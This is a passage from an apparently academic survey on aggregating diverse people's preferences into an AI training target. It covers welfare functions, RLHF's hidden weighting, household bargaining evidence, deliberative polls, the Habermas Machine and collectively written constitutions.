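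In set 2, protecting the worst-off means choosing B over A, which takes 9 points from each of three people to give 3 points to each of the other two. Maximising the product usually protects the worst-off less strictly, because doubling one person's welfare makes up for halving another's. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the group and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but for one person from each half the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare is higher for the first answer. In set 2, A loses under Nash welfare only because two people get exactly nothing. If they got 0.1 each, A's product would be 10 and A would win.

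The choice of rule also affects whether a bland compromise counts as a fault. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of reader. The first gets 4 points from a long summary and 1 from a medium one, the second gets 4 from a short summary and 1 from a medium one, and the third gets 1 from a medium summary and nothing from the others. Adding up the points favours the long or short summary, which score 4 each, over the medium one, which scores 3. Pooled training favours the medium summary, which the paper calls "mediocrity promotion". But multiplying the readers' points, or maximising the points of the worst-off reader, would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives every reader something.

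### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum that doesn't start from a view about fairness. It has three premises:

- Each member's preferences among gambles are consistent enough that the member maximises expected utility.
- The group's preferences among gambles are consistent in the same way.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

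Harsanyi proved that the group's score must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + \text{constant}.$$

The proof starts from the third premise, which says that the group's score depends only on the list of members' utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of the two options' utilities, and by the second premise it gives the group the average of the two group scores. The same holds for any other odds, with weighted averages. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

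Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Some could be zero or negative unless the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and nobody opposes. Equal weights require a common scale for members' utilities and a further assumption that the group treats its members alike. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify training a model towards the population's average utility.

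Critics have challenged the second premise. Suppose two housemates want the same spare room equally badly. The sum of their utilities is the same whether the older one gets it, the younger one gets it or they toss a coin, yet many people think the toss is fairer. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer the toss, and a group with that preference is not maximising expected utility. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices among gambles and may not measure how well off anyone is, so someone could accept the theorem and still deny that the sum measures the group's welfare.

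### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

The older objection is that adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and Arrow agreed. Multiplying the two dissenters' scores in set 2 by five would not change their choices, even among gambles, but it would raise B's total from 9 to 33, and B would beat A.

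Sen replied that we often don't need an exact exchange rate between people. We can be confident without one that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome didn't outweigh the Romans' losses. The same reasoning applies to the household. In set 1, B has the higher total unless a point for one of the two is worth less than 0.3 of a point for one of the three. In set 2, A has the higher total unless that point is worth more than 4.5 points for one of the three. Anyone who thinks the true rate lies between 0.3 and 4.5 can accept both results.

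Another reply is to adopt a convention, such as stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10. In set 2 this gives B 23 points, still fewer than A's 30. The convention limits how much people can gain by exaggerating, but it gives somebody who hardly cares about recordings as much influence as somebody who fears them.

Nash welfare avoids the problem of scale, since multiplying one person's scores by five multiplies every option's product by five and leaves the ranking the same. But it needs a meaningful zero. The worst-off rule also needs one in practice, because it must compare people's levels of welfare. Suppose we add 4 to every score of the two dissenters in set 2, so that they score A at 4, B at 7 and C at 5. This doesn't change the differences between options or A's 21-point lead in the sum, but A now also wins under Nash welfare and the worst-off rule.

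This matters for training because comparisons show only differences between options, not a person's overall level of welfare. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's scores that gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the comparisons. They conclude that developers can't use comparisons alone to build a well-defined target from the worst-off rule or Nash welfare. They consider equal weights the natural choice, but accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

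### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a training method around the worst-off rule. They first prove that a single reward model must fall short for some groups. Their lower bound on a group's loss rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

The method therefore learns several reward models. It starts with a guess about which judges belong together, fits a reward model to each group, and uses the fitted models to improve the guess. Repeating these steps is known as expectation-maximisation. The language model then learns to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst:

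$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

In one test, most judges wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A model trained on one pooled score wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method did better than existing ones, both with GPT-2 and with the larger Tulu2-7B. However, the two groups' preferences didn't conflict, because a review can be both positive and short. When two groups want opposite things, as in the household, the method can only affect how much each group loses.

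The lack of a fixed zero point is also a problem here, because adding a constant to all the scores from one group's reward model can change which group counts as worst off without making the model fit the comparisons any worse. Developers could measure each group's gain over the starting model's answers, but that assumes the starting model treats the groups equally well.

*MPO* (2025) also reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning is resource-intensive. The choice among the three welfare functions seems to have less effect on how much data is needed. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) finds that, once developers have learned a separate reward for each party, the error shrinks at the same rate for all three functions as the data grow.

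### Why comparisons hide total welfare

When people choose with some randomness, vote shares carry some information about how strongly they prefer one option to another, but Halpern and colleagues explain that this information isn't enough to identify total welfare. It would be enough only if the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with the difference in utility, and in the Bradley–Terry model the probability levels off as the difference grows.

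Aouad and colleagues illustrate this with an old option and a new one. The new option gives 70% of people 1 point more than the old one, and gives the other 30% $M$ points less. People choose between the options according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Minority's loss, $M$ | Share of choices for the new option | Average gain from the new option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | −2.3 |
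| 100 | 51.2% | −29.3 |

The standard fit favours the new option in every row. Once the minority rejects it nearly every time, a stronger dislike can't change their choices, so the data look the same however badly they suffer.

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much weight the standard fit gives each person in an idealised case, where utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features and the feature differences between compared answers follow a bell curve. The fit then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. This gives more weight to people who are less sure of what they want, a weighting few would choose on purpose.

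*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the gap differently. After RLHF has finished fitting, giving slightly more weight to one source of training data might still raise total welfare, while giving more to another might lower it. RLHF only makes these effects cancel out on average. If the weights maximised total welfare, the effect would be zero for every source.

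The sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues' remedy, is fitted to match the direction of as many choices as possible, regardless of how lopsided each vote is. They prove that it ranks options by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with AI "digital twins" of real people, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry assumption rules out a small group with intense feelings on one side, like the one in the table. The assumption also fails in set 1 of the household example, where the majority prefers A but B has the higher total utility.

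### Asking each person a second question

Most training data record a single choice and not who made it, so a group whose members waver looks the same as one whose members disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and people picked an option only because the form required one.

Asking the same person twice helps distinguish wavering from firm disagreement. Suppose a question splits a group 60 to 40. Two people picked at random will disagree 48% of the time, whether members waver or hold fixed views. One person asked twice will also give different answers 48% of the time if everyone is wavering, but never if everyone's view is fixed. A fixed view may still be a mild one. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data.

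A second question on a different subject can reveal more. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. A person who cares a great deal about privacy must therefore care less about everything else.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, provided the questions cover every trade-off between features. We can treat each question as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. The average of these arrows over all questions, each weighted by the share of people who prefer the answer it points to, points in the same direction as the average person's weights. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the equal-length assumption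 fixes how one person's intensity compares with another's.

One comparison per person doesn't reveal inequality. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every question splits evenly. Some options leave both camps nearly indifferent and others please one camp and upset the other, but the average is zero for all of them. Two comparisons per person show which answers the same person tends to give. Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and therefore to pursue goals that take inequality into account. Asking each person a single question about whether they strongly prefer an answer also works, for almost any definition of "strongly". Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak.

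Another option is to show people three answers and ask for the best. Suppose X, Y and Z each win half their head-to-head comparisons. If people's feelings about the three are unrelated, about a third of people will pick each one. But if everyone likes X and Y about equally, about half will pick Z, and the rest will split between X and Y. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that best-of-three choices can distinguish these cases and pairwise choices can't. In their model, utilities follow a bell curve, and best-of-three choices reveal the averages and correlations. But even best-of-three choices can't reveal how satisfied anyone is overall, or the scale of the population's utilities.

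Shirali and colleagues found a surprising way to recover the sum without estimating anyone's intensity. If everybody judges the same pair independently by the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that they all choose Y, divided by the chance that they all choose Z, is

$$\prod_i \frac{P_i(Y \succ Z)}{P_i(Z \succ Y)} = e^{\sum_i (u_i(Y) - u_i(Z))}.$$

A unanimous vote is therefore more likely for whichever answer has the higher total. In the earlier example, seven of ten people gain 1 point from the new option and three lose 3. The total change is −2, so all ten are about seven times as likely to agree on the old option as on the new one, although most individual choices favour the new one.

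However, these ten people would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any method in a broad family that trains the language model directly on comparisons can find the best average only if it discards every split vote. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, training on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the data, but requires more resources.

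All of these results rely on assumptions about the form of people's utilities or choices. Under those assumptions, a developer can learn a good deal about the trade-offs people would make. The results don't answer Robbins, because the developer still has to decide that one person's unit of utility equals another's.

### Treating a family as one person

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain how families spend their money. Doss and Quisumbing (2019) review the history in *Understanding rural household behavior*. The unitary model, which Gary Becker made standard, treats a family as a single decision-maker. It assumes either that everyone has the same preferences and pools their income, or that one member decides for all.

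Pierre-André Chiappori and others developed the collective model, in which members can want different things. In the common version, the family never passes up a chance to make one member better off without making another worse off. With two adults, it then behaves as if it were maximising

$$\mu\,u_1 + (1-\mu)\,u_2$$

within its budget. This looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, but the weight $\mu$ describes the family's balance of power and says nothing about whether that balance is fair. It depends partly on how well each adult could manage alone. Doss and Quisumbing point out that women's wages can affect how a household divides its resources even if the woman in that household has no job, because they change what she could earn if she left. Property and divorce laws can have a similar effect.

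The two models make different predictions about whether it matters which family member receives money. If a family acts as one person, only its total income should affect what it buys. In the collective model, money paid to one adult can increase that adult's weight and so change what the family buys.

The best-known test used a British reform of the late 1970s. The government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. By 1980 the benefit was worth about £500 a year to a family with two children, or roughly 8% of average male earnings. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. The reform made a good test because the government moved the money, whereas differences in wives' earnings may have causes that also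 affect what families buy. But Julie Hotchkiss later found a similar shift towards women's clothing among couples without children, who received no benefit, so the reform may not explain the whole change.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the British case. Studies in Côte d'Ivoire found that families spent men's and women's incomes differently. In Malawi, Anna Josephson rejected full pooling even after accounting for income that couples earned jointly, though household members partly insured one another against bad luck. Doss and Quisumbing report that early tests often rejected the unitary model.

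Some families don't behave efficiently either, as the collective model assumes they do. Christopher Udry found that households in Burkina Faso could have grown more food by moving fertiliser from the husband's fields to the wife's. Among herders in East Africa, husbands placed the home further from town to limit their wives' milk sales. No fixed weight can explain a choice that leaves everyone with less than they could have had. Doss and Quisumbing also warn against seeing only rivalry within families, since members share property, work and children, and often make decisions together.

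### Spouses' accounts of who decides

If bargaining power determines the weights, a developer might try asking people how much power each of them has. In 2010, interviewers put this question to 1,851 farming couples in rural Tanzania. Each spouse, interviewed alone, divided ten beans between husband and wife to show who had more say in each of 13 decisions, including which crops to grow, how to spend the money and what to feed the family (Anderson, Reynolds and Gugerty, 2017, *Husband and Wife Perspectives on Farm Household Decision-making Authority*).

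On average, husbands and wives seemed to agree, and their estimates of the wife's share rarely differed by as much as a fifth of a bean. For food, husbands gave wives 4.86 beans and wives gave themselves 4.99. Both spouses' estimates gave wives less than half the say on nearly every other decision.

The averages hid large disagreements within couples. On every question, some spouses' answers were seven or more beans apart. In some couples, both spouses claimed a decision, while in others each assigned it to the other, and these errors cancelled out in the averages. Couples were less likely to agree if the wife spent more time working for the market. These wives claimed more authority, but their husbands didn't credit them with it.

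Anderson and colleagues cite similar findings from India, where up to half of couples gave inconsistent accounts of the wife's part in buying food, jewellery and major household items. Some of the inconsistency may come from how people understand the question, since "having a say" can mean anything from giving an opinion to making the final choice. Farming couples in Tanzania may also differ considerably from families with a home assistant. Still, asking only one spouse who is in charge looks like a poor way to set anyone's weight.

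### What a system could learn from a household's choices

Many home systems learn from what people do, such as which settings they keep and what they order. If the collective model is roughly right, those choices already reflect the family's balance of power, so a system that treats them as the family's preferences may learn mainly what whichever member has more power wants. This is an inference from household economics, as none of the studies both tested an AI system and measured bargaining power at home.

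Suppose one partner prefers deleting recordings by 2 points and the other prefers keeping them by 5. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, deletion scores 1.6 and keeping scores 1.0, so the couple always deletes. A system observing them would infer that the household prefers deletion, although keeping the recordings would score higher if both partners had equal weight. If the second partner then got a better job and the weights became equal, the couple would start keeping recordings, and the system would wrongly infer that their preferences had changed.

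This might happen with ordinary purchases. In a study of cooking stoves that Anderson and colleagues quote, women had stronger preferences for healthier stoves, because they did most of the cooking, but lacked the authority to buy them. A shopping assistant trained on those families' purchases would probably infer that the families didn't much want a healthier stove.

More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the weaker partner's preferences affect the choices too little to detect. Choices that affect only one person would help more. Clothing was useful in the British study because it is usually clear who will wear it, and a home assistant has similar data, such as the settings for one person's bedroom. For shared settings, a developer would have to ask each person separately, as the interviewers in Tanzania did, and keep their answers from the rest of the household.

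## Seeking a statement the group accepts after discussion

Asking each person separately, as the interviewers in Tanzania did, stops a dominant partner from answering for both. But it also records what people want before they have heard anyone else's reasons. Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh the arguments for and against each option, and its advocates think preferences recorded without it are a poor basis for a target. One of the five adults may want the home assistant to delete recordings at once, without knowing that a forgetful housemate replays them every evening. After learning this, that person might agree to keep them for a day. Even if nobody changes their mind, the people who lose the vote have been heard, which gives them more reason to accept the result.

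*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, critics complained that the formula for allocating kidneys might discriminate against older people and ignore medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the trade-offs in several rounds of public consultation, which produced a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

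In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) expect that collective control of AI will usually need some deliberation while people form their preferences, because most people affected by an AI system are not experts in machine learning. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that ordinary people may have more scope for real deliberation than politicians, who have parties to obey and positions they were elected to defend.

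### How a shared scale removes cycles

Discussion can make a group's preferences easier to combine even if everyone keeps the same favourite. In the household of three whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the third member ranked keeping recordings for a month (C) first, not keeping them at all (A) second, and keeping them for a day (B) last. If the others persuade this member that storing recordings for a day is more useful than not storing them, the member still prefers a month but now ranks a day second.

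| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Member 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Member 3 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

B now beats both A and C, each by two votes to one. The members still have three different favourites, but the majority votes no longer form a circle, because all three members judge the options on the same scale, from short storage to long.

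List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call this agreement on what the dispute is about meta-agreement. For example, people discussing energy might notice that the main trade-off is between cost and the environment, and learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. If each person then picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on this scale, the group's preferences are single-peaked, which rules out cycles by Black's theorem.

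Large groups rarely fit one line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come:

$$S = \frac{\text{largest number of people whose rankings fit one line}}{\text{number of people}}.$$

In the household, S rises from 2/3 to 1. If nobody is indifferent between options, S is at least $2^{k-1}/k!$ for $k$ options, which is 2/3 for three options and 1/3 for four. Each line fits $2^{k-1}$ of the $k!$ possible rankings, so the share of the group that a line fits, averaged over all lines, is $2^{k-1}/k!$, and the best line fits at least that share.

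### Thirteen issues before and after a weekend of discussion

List and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls, which asked people to rank options on 13 issues. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with a neutral moderator, question experts and then answer the same survey again.

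| Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with little previous public debate (electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing near New Haven) | 49% | 63% |
| Three on broader goals for electricity supply in Texas | 31% | 42% |
| Three with much previous debate (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, New Haven's airport) | 75% | 74% |

Discussion brought people closer to a shared scale on issues they hadn't debated much before. This is encouraging for AI systems, since few households or towns have debated at length what an assistant should remember. The shift averaged 15 points among people who knew the most about the subject afterwards and 5 points among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to it. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Most or all of the shift on tax sharing came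 while each half was discussing it.

On nine of the 13 issues, the participants' first choices were more scattered after the weekend than before it.

However, all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before anyone met, so discussion made cycles less likely but didn't remove one that would have prevented a majority choice. Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, also use computer simulations to argue that the standard account of how discussion prevents cycles needs qualifying. Ordering positions along one line may also leave out what matters to somebody. For example, a housemate who cares about who consented to a recording, and not how long the device keeps it, has no natural place on a scale of storage time.

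The change in winners seems more important for choosing a target. The Condorcet winner changed after discussion on eight of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, 69% of those with a clear first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants and 17% wanted energy conservation. After the weekend, 29% wanted wind or solar and 51% wanted conservation. A target based on the first survey would have followed a preference that many people gave up within days. The share of factual questions that participants answered correctly also rose after the weekend, by an average of 22 percentage points on the issues where List and colleagues could measure it.

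### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Few groups can spare a weekend and a panel of experts for each decision. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a quicker procedure, the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Members of a small group never talk to one another. They communicate through an AI mediator:

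1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion on a question and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Several runs of this simulated election produce a shortlist.
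5. The members rank the shortlist themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each member privately criticises the statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revisions, and the members vote again.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If three options form a circle, it ignores the narrowest majority, as Ranked Pairs did for the 23 voters. For longer circles, it compares chains of majority victories by their weakest link. Drafts with nearly the same wording don't split the vote, which avoids one of the problems with pooled scores.

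But this is still majority rule. If the five adults' only options were A, B and C, the Schulze method would choose A, instant deletion, which two of them rank last. A compromise has to come from the drafting. Suppose the model writes D, "keep recordings for a day, but delete any recording at once if someone asks". If the two who dislike A prefer D, then D beats A as long as one of the other three also prefers it. If all three still prefer A, A wins, however much the other two object.

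*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence, so that they can avoid the statements they disagree with most. It also examines whether a shortlist of four is long enough when the number of possible statements is practically unlimited.

### What happened when people used it

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly recruited online. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler and colleagues also formed 75 groups of six to compare the system with human mediators, and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's.

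Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, who also had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs', but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might simply have valued the version they had worked on longer, so Tessler and colleagues tested another 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system drafted some of the statements without using them. Groups ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher than those that didn't.

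Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, which grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side increases this difference by 40 points, so the net effect was about one such switch for every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

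People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge. But opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI specifically.

To measure how much weight the statements gave minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority, and minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after criticism. People's own positions, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

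Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

Later critics have mostly questioned what these results mean instead of repeating the experiment. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the results can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or were shown wording that nobody minded. It suggests testing whether participants integrated one another's perspectives. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus.

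Members can endorse a principle such as "keep recordings no longer than necessary" and still want different rules, which is a problem for a collective target. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful in a debate but doesn't specify what a device should do. A household would have to ask the system for a specific rule and check that members understand it the same way.

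The procedure also leaves out much of what advocates of deliberation value. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, it doesn't inform participants about the subject. They get no briefings and hear from no experts, so five misinformed people could agree on a statement based on false beliefs.

### Several statements instead of one

A divided group may have no single statement worth agreeing on, as in the town where young and old disagreed over how much the council's assistant should remember. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents the group proportionally. With two statements, each half of this town could have its own.

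The method produces a list of $k$ statements for $n$ people and assigns each statement to about $n/k$ of them. Fish and colleagues want to guarantee that no group big enough to deserve a statement is ignored. The list fails this test if there is a statement $\alpha$ and a rating $\theta$ such that at least $n/k$ people rate $\alpha$ at $\theta$ or higher and their own assigned statement below $\theta$.

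To produce a list of five statements for 100 people, the language model first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The method adds that statement to the list and assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80 people, continuing until the list has five statements.

To see why this meets the guarantee, suppose that 20 people would all give a missing statement at least 5 but all rate their assigned statements below 5. When the first of them was assigned a statement, all 20 were still waiting, so the model could have chosen the missing statement, which had at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The statement it chose instead must also have had at least 20 such ratings. The people assigned to it were the 20 who rated it highest, so they all gave it at least 5, which contradicts the assumption that the first person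 rated it below 5.

The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests on a scale from 0 to 6, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93, and it correctly ordered 87% of pairs of differing ratings. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved that a modified method still gives a weaker guarantee when the model makes mistakes. If predictions are never off by more than 1 point, and the model always finds a statement with at least 80% of the greatest possible support, a valid complaint needs 25 people instead of 20, and each must rate their own statement more than 2 points below the threshold that the missing statement meets.

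In the main pilot, 100 Americans described their views on abortion, and the system wrote five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of them said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

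A simpler method did nearly as well. When Fish and colleagues just gave a language model everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings. The methods differed more in a check for ignored groups. With the new method's list, at most six people preferred the same statement from the other list to their own, compared with 12 for the simple method's list. Both numbers are below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, but the check covered only ten of all possible statements.

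According to Boehmer and colleagues, an earlier pilot used the method to represent Americans' views on how far chatbots should personalise their answers. Such a list would show a developer which views to take into account, but if the system needs one setting, somebody still has to choose between them.

### Pressure, unequal voice and bland results

People may give way in a discussion because they feel outnumbered rather than convinced. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines whether discussion makes group members more alike, drives them to extremes or lets some of them dominate, and emphasises that the results depend on how organisers design the discussion. The Habermas Machine reduces social pressure by keeping opinions private, and its users almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But those users were strangers. Keeping opinions private would help less in a family of four,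 where everyone will know who wrote that parents shouldn't read a teenager's messages.

Writing in private doesn't give everyone an equal voice either. Each member has one vote in the simulated election, but the model predicts that vote from a paragraph the member wrote. In their later article, Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be wrong for people who express themselves less clearly or don't write standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings. The system also relies on people being sincere, and someone who uses it every week might learn which exaggerations shift the result in their favor.

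Other researchers want to reduce the effort of taking part. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators save work for the organisers, but participants still have to read, write and return. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This could allow many more people to take part. But members who leave the discussion to their representatives don't hear one another's reasons, and hearing those reasons was much of the argument for deliberating.

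Any method that rewards broad acceptance, including pooled scores, can favor bland statements. Tessler and colleagues found that statements for small groups were informative, but they warn that a much larger group might get something short and empty. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each agreeing on a statement. The system would then seek agreement among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. They haven't tested this, and working in stages could repeat the problem with counting households instead of people. If every stage followed its majority, a view could win with six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 of the 1,000 residents.

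The mediator may also steer people. *Toward building deliberative digital media* raises the concern that showing people an AI-written consensus could amount to "leading the witness". In the representative UK sample, Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side the statements favoured and the direction groups moved. That is reassuring, but the test covered only nine questions and one model.

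An AI system can also help people discuss a disagreement without writing the group's conclusion for them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive online conversations. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. A household that worries about an AI steering its decision might prefer this kind of help, followed by an ordinary vote.

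We also don't know how long the changes last. List and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the weekend, and Tessler and colleagues did so immediately after the session. If opinions drift back within a month, a device would be following a preference that its owners held only briefly. Repeating the vote a few weeks later, before anyone changes the device's settings, would be a simple precaution.

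### Households and small localities

The New Haven poll is the closest of these studies to a real local decision. It brought together 132 people from the area to discuss the airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. On tax sharing, the proportion whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 52% to 80%, the largest increase on any of the 13 issues. The options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they already had a natural order. Storage times also have a natural order, but a choice between a talkative assistant and a discreet one may not.

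Boehmer and colleagues tried their method on comments from 41 participants in an online consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The method divided a limit of 164 words among statements, giving more space to more widely held views. Its list scored an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a list written by a language model that was simply asked for one. But a language model also supplied the scores, and the participants never saw the statements.

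Tessler and colleagues suggest neighbourhood associations and school boards as some of the most practical places to use AI mediation, but they report no trials there. None of the experiments described here tested the process within a household. The Habermas Machine's groups were about that size, but their members didn't have to live together afterwards. Private, written mediation may suit strangers better than a family, for whom trust and goodwill can matter as much as the wording of a rule. It also takes about 15 minutes to settle one question, which seems reasonable for deciding how long to keep recordings, but few families would do it for every setting on the device.

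## Writing shared principles from public input

The Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes to settle one question, and a household or town may have hundreds of questions about how an assistant should behave. A group could instead agree on written principles and have a model apply them. People who want different answers to a question may still accept the same principles. Written principles are also easier to check than a reward model, because anyone can read them, object to a sentence and notice when they change.

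Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, starts from such a text, which the company calls a constitution. A language model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy". Developers then train on these picks much as they would on people's comparisons. Bachmann and colleagues observe that researchers usually take the constitution as given, so in practice a company's board may decide what it contains.

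### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write a constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

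Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 seed statements as examples. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275 statements.

Polis works out opinion groups from the votes. Each person's votes form a row of numbers, one for each statement. Principal components analysis finds the two directions in which these rows differ most and uses them to place each person on a flat map, near people who voted similarly. K-means clustering then puts a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In this case there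 were two groups.

Each statement $s$ then gets a score for group-aware consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of the groups $g$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

As with Nash welfare, multiplying the groups' agreement rates makes it hard for strong support in one group to make up for weak support in another. Suppose the groups have 900 and 100 members, and everyone in the large group and half of the small group agree with a statement. It scores .50, although 95% of people agree with it. A statement with 75% support in each group scores higher, at .56. But multiplying protects only the groups that Polis detects. If a minority is spread evenly across both groups, its objections barely lower either group's agreement rate.

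Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models. This put the cutoff at .723, without any vote on how much agreement a principle should need. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it. Matching the length made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail.

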